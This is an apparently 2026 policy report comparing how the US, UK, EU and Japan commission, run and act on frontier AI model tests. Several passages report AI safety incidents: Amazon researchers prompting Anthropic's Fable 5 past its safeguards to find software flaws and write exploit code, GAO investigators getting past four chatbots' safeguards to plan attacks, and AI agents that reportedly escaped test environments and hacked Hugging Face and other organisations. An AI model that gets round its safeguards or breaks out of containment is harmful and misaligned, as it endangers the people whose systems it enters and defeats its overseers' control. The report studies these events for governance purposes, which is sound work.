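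A government could keep 21 specialists in the centre and place one in each of seven departments. The seven liaison posts would cost about $2.5 million a year, a quarter of the centre's budget, so the departments should pay for them. Departments should also consider training their own officials instead of bringing in AI engineers. A finance official who spends six months at the centre will not learn to build a cyber range, but could learn enough to ask useful questions about one. That is probably easier than teaching an engineer how a ministry reaches decisions. Britain plans to train more such people at an NCSC centre in Manchester for government cyber and AI experts, which HM Treasury announced in October. Liaison staff should return to the centre regularly, because a specialist who left in April 2026 would have missed most of the progress from Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts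 to Zero Energy.

### Experts who come from developers

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. They may still own shares in those companies. Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict of interest, but these experts may also hope to return, feel loyal to former colleagues, judge a rival company too harshly, or assume that their old employer's way of measuring a danger is the right one.

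Burns's removal, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* linked to past work for Anthropic, is the clearest recent case of a government excluding someone who had worked for an AI company. Concern about a director's former employer is legitimate, especially when the government is in a dispute with that company. But if governments applied the same rule to everyone, CAISI would also lose Christiano, and UK AISI could not have hired Leung, who led OpenAI's governance team, or its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

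Suppose ten of a centre's specialists come from the five large American developers, two from each. If they stay out of tests on their former employer's models, the centre loses two of the ten for any one test. If the centre refuses to hire from developers, it has none of them for any test and depends more on the companies to explain their own models. A hiring ban meant to protect the centre's independence might therefore reduce it.

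Replacing such people is difficult because companies pay more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with drawing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. Xander Davies, an American who leads one of its teams, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. CAISI could not recruit a British equivalent because it requires US citizenship. That rule simplifies clearances, but it leaves a small centre with fewer candidates and makes a ban on former company staff more damaging.

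Experts who have never worked for a developer can also have a conflict of interest. HM Treasury announced £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, not to test those companies' models. But a health ministry that needed help writing a requirement on pathogens might turn to the lab's scientists, whose research could by then depend on the companies' goodwill.

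The ministry should use pathogen experts' knowledge but have someone else set the threshold. Former employees of a developer can also explain how its models work and suggest ways around the safeguards, while a colleague without ties to the developer decides what result would count as dangerous. The requirement should name everyone who helped write it and list their links with developers, so that the decision owner can consider those links before acting on the evaluators' answer.

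## Overlapping and ad hoc demands in the United States in 2026

In early May 2026 the United States had a testing centre (CAISI), a taskforce of more than ten agencies and testing agreements with five developers, but no public rule about which test result should stop a release or who could stop it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown in April how fast hacking ability was rising, and over the next few months several offices made their own demands of developers and of CAISI. Many of these were *ad hoc demands*, meaning requests outside the agreed process, usually at short notice. Officials had some excuse, because the process President Trump ordered in June was not ready until August.

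### The withdrawn announcement and the halt to reports

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation, Transformer reported. The terms are still public only because a press release service kept a copy. White House officials told CAISI to take the page down while they completed the executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times.

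The agreements seem to have survived, since CAISI kept testing models. But NIST had used the page to tell developers that CAISI was their primary point of contact in government. A single point of contact works only if people know who it is, and by June neither developers nor departments could rely on that description.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The next week, the Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out the order. CAISI still published at least one in July, a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The reason for the halt should have expired with the order's deadline of 1 August. Members of Congress began asking about the halt that month. In November, the Associated Press found that CAISI had still not resumed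 its reports.

The halt stopped the last step in the process, getting the evaluator's findings to the people who use them. A state health department or a small bank could read a public report without a security clearance or anyone's permission.

Some officials also thought the order told a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing, and they were upset with Cairncross for taking more control of testing. The dispute was not simply between security officials and industry, because OpenAI, a leading developer, wanted a strong government tester and spoke to officials about preserving CAISI's power. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation whoever ran it.

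### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released for general use with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

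After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security barred Anthropic on 12 June from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. It also noted Anthropic's statement that the government had not given the company detailed written support for the government's position.

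A one-page requirement would have forced someone to state what officials needed to know, which was whether the bypass gave foreign hackers anything they couldn't already get from models on sale. Anthropic made that comparison itself and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also reported that at least eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

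Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, so a government evaluator should have run the comparison before Commerce acted. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier. Checking a handful of flaws against a few older models would probably have taken days. If that delay seemed too dangerous, officials could have asked for a short pause while CAISI checked.

The restrictions instead lasted nearly three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often.

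Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The word "approve" is surprising because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any compulsory licence. In his letter to the company, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

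CAISI did help resolve the situation. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Because of the halt on CAISI's reports, the public learned of this conclusion from Anthropic, whose product CAISI had tested.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month, and opened it to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing so strict. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the government had requested the limit but said only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with officials. Approving each company would give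 the government something close to a licensing power, which receiving a list of them would not.

An unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. Under the executive order, both offices only advise the three officials who design the testing process. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, also an adviser under the order, spoke to OpenAI CEO Sam Altman two days before the launch. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

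Requiring every department's approval gives the most cautious one a veto. Suppose seven departments each test a harmless model, each wrongly objects 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If the departments test in turn and each needs a week, testing takes seven weeks, well beyond the order's 30 days.

It was unclear where the request came from or why it was made. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI said the model did not reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking, because it found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Both descriptions could be right. OpenAI also reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text. If a threshold had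 been written in advance, OpenAI would have known which of these results mattered.

The terms of the government's 30-day limit were also undefined. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), the governance consultant Michelle De Mooy points out that nobody had settled when the clock starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when time runs out. The 30 days were already over if OpenAI's month of previews counted, but had not begun if they started with the new framework. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one.

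### The secret framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework for testing models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also secret.

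Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit organisation, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued. In September it narrowed its request to four subjects:

- the text of the framework
- the terms that companies received for joining GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse
- the documents that identify the "trusted partners" who get models early
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

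The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to release key documents despite an agreement with the group that month.

The government's letter of 30 October confirms that the framework exists. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the letter and its index, which list 30 records totalling 60 pages. The government withheld every page. One record is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. To withhold it, the government cited the exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal discussion. The index also lists a draft executive order of 24 May, which it describes as discussing authorities between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office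 of Legal Counsel. This suggests that the cyber director's office helped to shape an order that gave it only an advisory role.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies had read the framework by September, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. A small developer can't prepare for a test it knows nothing about, and a department outside the small group in charge may not know whether its question belongs in the framework or with CAISI.

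### The autumn

The administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where, according to CNA, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. An unnamed White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI. The informal reporting to a White House office became public in November, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI from the Associated Press.

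Other parts of government also started inquiries. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over an incident in which its models escaped control and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The commission's chairman is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so OpenAI may face the same regulator as both investigator and coordinator.

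GAO, which works for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* described the results, which GAO released on 18 November. GAO tested two of the products with a scenario about an explosive device and the other two with one about an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators got past each product's safeguards in less than 12 hours and judged the resulting plans largely viable. GAO acknowledged running too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products. Even so, it examined explosives, which the cyber framework leaves out, and published its main findings while CAISI could not publish its own.

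According to CNA, officials met signatories of the AI accord on 3 December to set dates for its promises, and repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The Associated Press had noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance with the accord, and the December dates leave open which agency will do so.

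### How firm the evidence is

The main events are well documented, but the accounts of who ordered them and why depend largely on people whom reporters did not name.

| Episode | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn announcement | CAISI announced the agreements and Commerce removed the page | White House officials ordered the removal |
| Halt to reports | CAISI stopped publishing most assessments | Cairncross was among those who told it to stop; officials complained about duplicated work |
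| Export controls | The dates, the Amazon report and the conditions in Lutnick's letter | How the president's advisers and business leaders influenced the decision |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI limited the launch at the government's request | Which offices asked, and that "Mythos-like" capability was the reason |
| Framework | A seven-page document exists and the government refuses to release it | None of the main facts |
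| CAISI and the White House | CAISI has no permanent leader | The informal reporting, the planned move and the reason for it |

A Commerce official describes an invitation to co-manage CAISI, while a White House official describes coordination problems. Both accounts are useful, but each official is defending a department. They agree that the White House was becoming more involved in running the centre, and that point is more reliable than either official's explanation for it.

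### Five kinds of failure

Duplication is the failure with the weakest evidence. CAISI was already testing frontier models when the order told three other agencies to build a cyber testing process, so the officials' complaint is plausible. But nobody has publicly identified a test that two agencies ran needlessly for the same purpose, and the NSA's secret information may make the second process a useful check. The evidence of repeated contact with developers is better. Anthropic said it had dealt with the cyber director's office, the science office, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies in the ten weeks before 30 June.

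The clearest gap is in what happens after release. The order gives the government access to a model before trusted partners receive it, but Amazon's report reached officials when Fable 5 was already on sale. CAISI's agreements allow it to test released models, but no public rule sets who must assess a newly discovered bypass, or how quickly. Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that uses four criteria: how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover. Government evaluators could use such a scale, but a department should set its own threshold for acting, because the companies have an interest in a high one.

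Behaviour outside human control also remains a gap. The framework covers hacking ability, and Stanciuc noted that the White House finished it only weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. De Mooy adds that several models working together can create risks that a test of one model will miss.

The conflict over authority was most visible with GPT-5.6. Two advisory offices reportedly asked for the limit, a third adviser wanted everyone's approval, and accounts of the request do not mention the three agencies in charge of the new process. In Anthropic's case, the Brennan Center objected that Commerce had only a consultative role in the testing process but claimed expansive power over access to models. Commerce was using a separate power, so it didn't need authority under the order. Developers face the problem that one part of government can accept a model and another can withdraw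 it three days later.

The criteria also seemed to change. Officials acted against Fable 5 because its safeguards could be bypassed, and reportedly against GPT-5.6 because of the model's abilities. A single rule could explain both decisions, such as a limit on any model with strong hacking skills until its safeguards satisfy the government, but nobody published one. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) complains that outsiders do not know what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

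Transformer described CAISI as peripheral to both decisions. It cited a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was not on the list. But Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and CAISI later tested the improved safeguards. This suggests that officials made little use of CAISI when they imposed the controls and more when they looked for a way to lift them. That is the wrong order, because a test is most useful before a decision that shuts down a product worldwide.

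### What the critics argue

Critics with different politics make similar complaints. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, generally opposes government approval of new technology. Its analyst Juan Londoño nevertheless argues that the White House's approach may be worse than a formal regulator, because a regulator set up by Congress would have to publish its reasons and let companies challenge them. Londoño writes that Anthropic said officials had tested its model and told the company it was safe, and that the government then justified the controls with only verbal evidence.

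*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that the president has taken control of releases without explicit authority from Congress. In it, Adam Conner imagines the White House secretly giving the Republican Party, but not the Democrats, early access to a new model before an election. Conner also wrote *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which Lawfare published in October, so the two articles give one person's view. In the later article, he also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters for allies.

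The fear of retaliation has some basis in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation of the company as a security risk on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another. Neither ruling shows why Commerce acted in June. The Brennan Center notes that the administration's allies deny any connection.

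The Brennan Center focuses on procedures missing from the order, asking who will have the final say if government testers and a developer disagree about a danger, or if the 30 days end before the tests are finished. A developer could in theory release the model anyway, but what happened to Anthropic might deter it.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, reaches much the same conclusion about licensing. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that voluntary testing would become compulsory approval in practice, and sees the events of June as confirmation. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, called the result "almost vibes-based" (Politico, quoted by PYMNTS). Khan thought the government had failed to hire the experts it needed and was now overreacting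 to risks it could have foreseen.

De Mooy offers the most practical alternative. Reviews would have a maximum length, and a developer could release its model when time ran out unless the government invoked a named legal power. Every decision would come with written reasons and a right of appeal. The public would receive yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. A department that asks for a test would also benefit, because it would know the last day the result could affect the release.

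### The government's case

Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Wall Street Journal that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" in which many agencies contributed and worked closely together. Involving many agencies makes sense, since no single one understands banks, hospitals and foreign hackers. But the officials had complained that two groups had the same job, and adding agencies does not decide which group should do it.

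The need for speed is a stronger argument. Mythos was far better than earlier models at exploiting software flaws, and an official who waits for a perfect test may act too late to prevent an attack. On 12 June the administration had a major company's report of a bypass, and the product was already in public use. But Mythos Preview had appeared in April, which left two months to agree on who would check such a report and what finding would justify a shutdown. Making those decisions in advance lets officials use an emergency power faster.

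The NSA also has reason to keep its exact threshold secret, because publishing it would help developers aim just below it and might show an enemy which attacks American testers can recognise. De Mooy accepts that some details should stay classified but points out that export rules have long stated publicly which encryption strengths and computer speeds they cover, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can measure the length of an encryption key, whereas a score for hacking ability depends on the test, so an exact figure could reveal something about the test. The government could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the maximum delay, the office that decides and the route for appeals, since none of these would help a developer cheat.

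CAISI's move towards the White House may be the most worthwhile change, and not only for the prominence and money its supporters expect. If Cairncross and Kratsios had received CAISI's findings directly in June, they could have put them before the president that day. But an informal arrangement does not protect findings they dislike, and Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who stopped CAISI's reports. The White House could protect such findings and keep the direct access by putting the arrangement in writing, naming the official who receives each result, and letting CAISI record its conclusions before anyone else comments on them.

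### Coordination or policy

The complaints that would disappear if every department knew its job and agreed with the others are about coordination, and the rest are about policy.

| Complaint | If the departments worked together perfectly | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Several offices made demands over GPT-5.6 | One office would make a single request | Coordination |
| Commerce acted on a bypass without an agreed test | CAISI would check it against older models first | Coordination |
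| Voluntary testing works like a licence | The government could still stop a release | Policy |
| Developers can't see the criteria or appeal | The criteria could still be secret | Policy |
| The president could favour or punish a company | The risk would remain, and departments might resist it less | Policy |
| CAISI no longer publishes most assessments | Departments would get the results, but the public would not | Both |
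| CAISI reports informally to the White House | Findings would reach decision-makers sooner, but its independence would still be in doubt | Both |

The critics' strongest language is mostly about policy. The Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to limit what the president can do, so a better queue for test requests would not satisfy them. Congress may take up the question soon, because Hassan will chair the Senate's homeland security committee and has promised that one of its first hearings will examine AI risks.

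The coordination failures are easier to correct. The president could name one office to make requests and, except in an emergency, require a CAISI test before any restriction. This is urgent because Emil Michael, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government will probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. Before that happens, Commerce should write down what finding would justify the controls, who will test for it and what a developer must do to have them lifted.

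## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan organise it

The American disputes of 2026 were partly about which office could make demands of developers. Other governments have divided that authority differently. Their arrangements can be compared by asking who may submit a requirement, who ranks it, who tests the model, and who acts on the result. Britain relies mainly on one well-funded institute and its contacts across government, the European Union on a law, and Japan on a council of ministries.

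### The United Kingdom

UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its existence. In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government work for the prime minister. Science went to an enlarged business department and digital government to the culture department, DCMS.

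The British government has published no formal process for departments to submit questions to UK AISI, and no form, timetable or list of who may ask. Two parliamentary answers deal with related matters. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinate the government's preparations for losing control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, described the institute's research on models that might evade human control and a fund of up to £27 million for outside research, but named no committee or procedure. Asked in March how the institute systematically receives information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure, Narayan described its work with developers and said it shares its insights with departments, but did not name a channel.

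Neither question was directly about how a department gets a test done, and an internal or secret procedure may exist. But a department that has never worked with UK AISI can't look up how to start.

Departments can influence the institute's work in at least three other ways, the first of which is joint work. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote that the institute works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) to assess what models can do in dual-use science, meaning research that could also help someone make a weapon. It draws on the NCSC's knowledge of cyberattacks, and its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office. A Home Office official with a question about fraud can therefore raise it with colleagues already designing tests. Kyle does not name the Treasury or the health department as partners,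 so an official worried about payment systems or hospitals might have to find a contact first.

Ministers can also give instructions. The same letter says that Kyle had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they come from. Kyle (2025) told Parliament the same day, in *AI Security Institute*, that the institute's work does not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that other DSIT programmes would deal with those subjects. This was better than dropping them silently, as the American instructions of 2025 did, because officials knew where else to take a question about discrimination. Now that DSIT has been abolished, ministers should say who is responsible for such questions.

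The third route is through personal ties between the institute's leaders and other parts of government. Jade Leung was the institute's chief technology officer when she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) said she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute and report directly to the prime minister and the science secretary. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, Henry de Zoete, was the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024 and led the work to establish the institute, according to the UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*.

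These contacts can get a worrying result to the prime minister in an afternoon. They work less well for a department whose officials don't know the right people. They can also disappear quickly. Beaumont left and Leung's full-time roles ended within about six weeks of each other.

#### Ranking and testing

UK AISI seems to do most of the ranking itself, within limits set by ministers. Before Nate Burnikell became its chief strategy officer, he was deputy director of its research unit, where he "set research strategy" and led the technical teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The AI Security Institute's *About* says the institute also has an advisory board of national security and machine learning experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Like any technical centre that draws up its own list, the institute is better placed to settle technical questions than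 a conflict between two ministers.

Burnham has created two bodies that could settle such a conflict, but neither has that job in any published document. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* says the AI Taskforce is meant to transform public services and encourage growth. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. At the end of November Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says the committee's purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. A committee of busy ministers should not rank every test, but it could approve the list of protected subjects and hear appeals.

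Parliament's experience shows the risk of having no agreed deadline for replies. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July 2026 to meet the institute and received no confirmation for almost two months. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained that the institute had then offered a date when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence for an inquiry rather than a test, and the institute was moving to another department and changing its director that summer. A department with a model arriving the following week could not wait that long.

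The institute does the general testing, with help from specialist partners, under voluntary agreements with developers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. The UK government also has broader agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which all include commitments to work with the institute.

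#### Acting on the results

UK AISI can't issue binding orders. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) replied for the government in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Lloyd (2025) described the institute's commitment to scientific research in *AI Security Institute*.

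Other people do act on the institute's findings, sometimes quickly. In the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, ministers wrote to business leaders about the growing threat of cyberattacks and cited the institute's test of the model (UK government, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, 2026). Beaumont reported that the institute has also run exercises with departments and national security partners to help them prepare for new capabilities.

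A result is also more useful if the department can fix what the testers find. The government has cut the time to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. At internal events, staff used frontier AI to search public-sector software and found more than 400 flaws, which the government then fixed. After an apparently AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. That review could produce good requirements for the institute, because each department should learn which of its systems would be most damaging to lose.

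Responsibility for responding is now more scattered. The AI minister works across two departments, and *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written by Dunlop for the Institute for Government, a think tank, argues that this will make coordination harder. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that cyber policy had moved to a department where it is outside the main remit. She questioned whether AI and cyber policy could stay coordinated, given how closely UK AISI and the NCSC must work together.

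The move to the Cabinet Office may partly make up for this, because the institute is now closer to officials who can deal with several departments at once. Burnham has also given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table. In October the government said DCMS, the NCSC and UK AISI would jointly develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. It also planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses. If Parliament passes suitable amendments, the institute could get the regular incident information that the minister could not point to in March.

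### The European Union

The EU settled many of these questions in advance in its AI Act. Once a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, or its developer knows that it will, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks it poses in the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

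A *code of practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns those duties into more specific questions. Companies sign it voluntarily, but signing makes it easier to show that they comply with the law. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
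- harmful manipulation of people.

American agencies have had the most trouble assigning the second of these questions. In Europe, developers that follow the code must answer it for every model with systemic risk, so officials don't need to find an agency willing to ask it. Ordinary fraud is not on the list, so the code is less helpful to an interior ministry that wants to know about scam emails. The code also requires developers to look for other systemic risks, but a developer might reasonably decide that a small increase in fraud is not one.

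#### Adding a question

A law can't foresee every question, so the AI Act provides ways to raise new ones.

| Who has a concern | What they can do under the AI Act | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel of independent experts | Send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk at EU level | The Commission, after informing the member states' board |
| National authority that supervises AI products | Ask the Commission to use its powers, where this is necessary for the authority's own work | The Commission |
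| Company that builds products on someone else's model | Complain that the model's developer has broken the rules | The AI Office |
| AI Office itself | Ask the developer for documents, then test the model | The AI Office, after consulting the board |

The table does not include finance ministries. A finance ministry that wanted to know whether a new model could reach a bank's payment server would have to persuade its country's AI authority or its country's representative on the board to take up the matter. It would also have to present the danger as one for the EU as a whole, because Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model only to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

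The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It must give the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the demand, and set a deadline. This resembles the one-page requirement, except that the Commission doesn't have to say what result would change its mind or which official will decide. It could easily add both to its internal file.

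The Act does not specify how the AI Office should choose between several worthwhile tests. The Office must consult the board of member states before an evaluation, but the board does not rank requests. The Office therefore has a good deal of freedom, and a small country with an unusual concern has no guarantee that the Office will test for it.

#### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing. The code also expects them to bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Developers send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of its release. In the finance ministry's example, the decision was due three weeks before the release, so that report would come too late.

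The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million. The contracts covered the code's four risks, wider risks to society, and software for testing AI agents. That sum is a small fraction of UK AISI's annual budget, but the AI Office can do less testing because developers must supply much of the evidence at their own expense. It still needs enough in-house specialists to notice when a developer has tested the wrong thing. A contractor that also works for developers would need to avoid testing its clients' models.

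Military and national security questions fall outside the Act, so each member state has to handle them itself. In 2025 France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security, which links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps to lead it. French defence officials can therefore take secret questions to the institute, while officials in countries without one may have nowhere to take theirs. Two countries could also test the same model for the same danger without knowing about each other's work.

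#### Powers to act, and their limits

The Commission has the strongest powers of any body in this comparison to act on a bad result. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official who decides may not read CAISI's findings, whereas the Commission both gathers the evidence and uses it. However, this means the Commission can overlook its own mistakes. Developers can challenge its decisions in court, which OpenAI could not easily do when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

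The first big test of these powers may come soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies have disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

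Some lawyers think the Act may not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could penalise a developer for failing to assess a released model, but not for letting an unreleased one break into a real company during a test. The exemption makes sense for a laboratory experiment that affects nobody outside, but less so once the experiment has reached someone else's computers. Whatever the outcome, the dispute shows that when the law fixes the questions, officials may have to argue about whether they are allowed to ask a new one.

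### Japan

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The institute serves the whole government. A council of ministries and agencies, chaired by the Cabinet Office, oversees it. The other nine founding government members were the National Security Secretariat, the cybersecurity centre, the police, the Digital Agency, and the ministries for communications, foreign affairs, education and science, the economy, and defence. Several public research bodies, including RIKEN, also take part.

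The council discusses the institute's main policies, and a steering committee below it handles more detailed matters. The ministries therefore set the agenda together, with the Cabinet Office as chair, rather than leaving it to the economy ministry that houses the institute. Police and defence officials both know where to raise a question, which is an advantage over the British arrangement.

The council's published role is to give general direction. It has no public method for comparing two requests, such as a score or a fixed number of testing days for each ministry. As a committee of equals, it may find it easier to approve a little of every request. The council's founding members did not include the health ministry or the Financial Services Agency, so a question about pathogens or banks would need a council member to sponsor it.

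Japan's 2025 law to promote AI created a headquarters for AI strategy, where departments can now take their disputes. The prime minister leads it, and every cabinet minister is a member. It is responsible for research, industry and public services as well as safety, so it is more likely to set priorities for the year than to decide which test to run first when a model arrives.

The institute is best known for its guidance. In September 2024 it published one guide on what to examine in an AI safety evaluation and another on red teaming. Companies can use both on their own systems. The institute also takes part in joint tests with institutes in other countries. Developers and the companies that use their models do much of the practical testing, which costs the government little and covers many more products than a small team could test. But the police can't learn from a guide whether a particular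 new model will help someone commit fraud in Japanese.

Japanese ministries act on the evidence mainly through existing laws. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved, but it sets no fines for ignoring the advice. To act on a worrying result, a ministry would therefore need either the developer's cooperation or a power under another law, and it should work out which it has before asking for the test.

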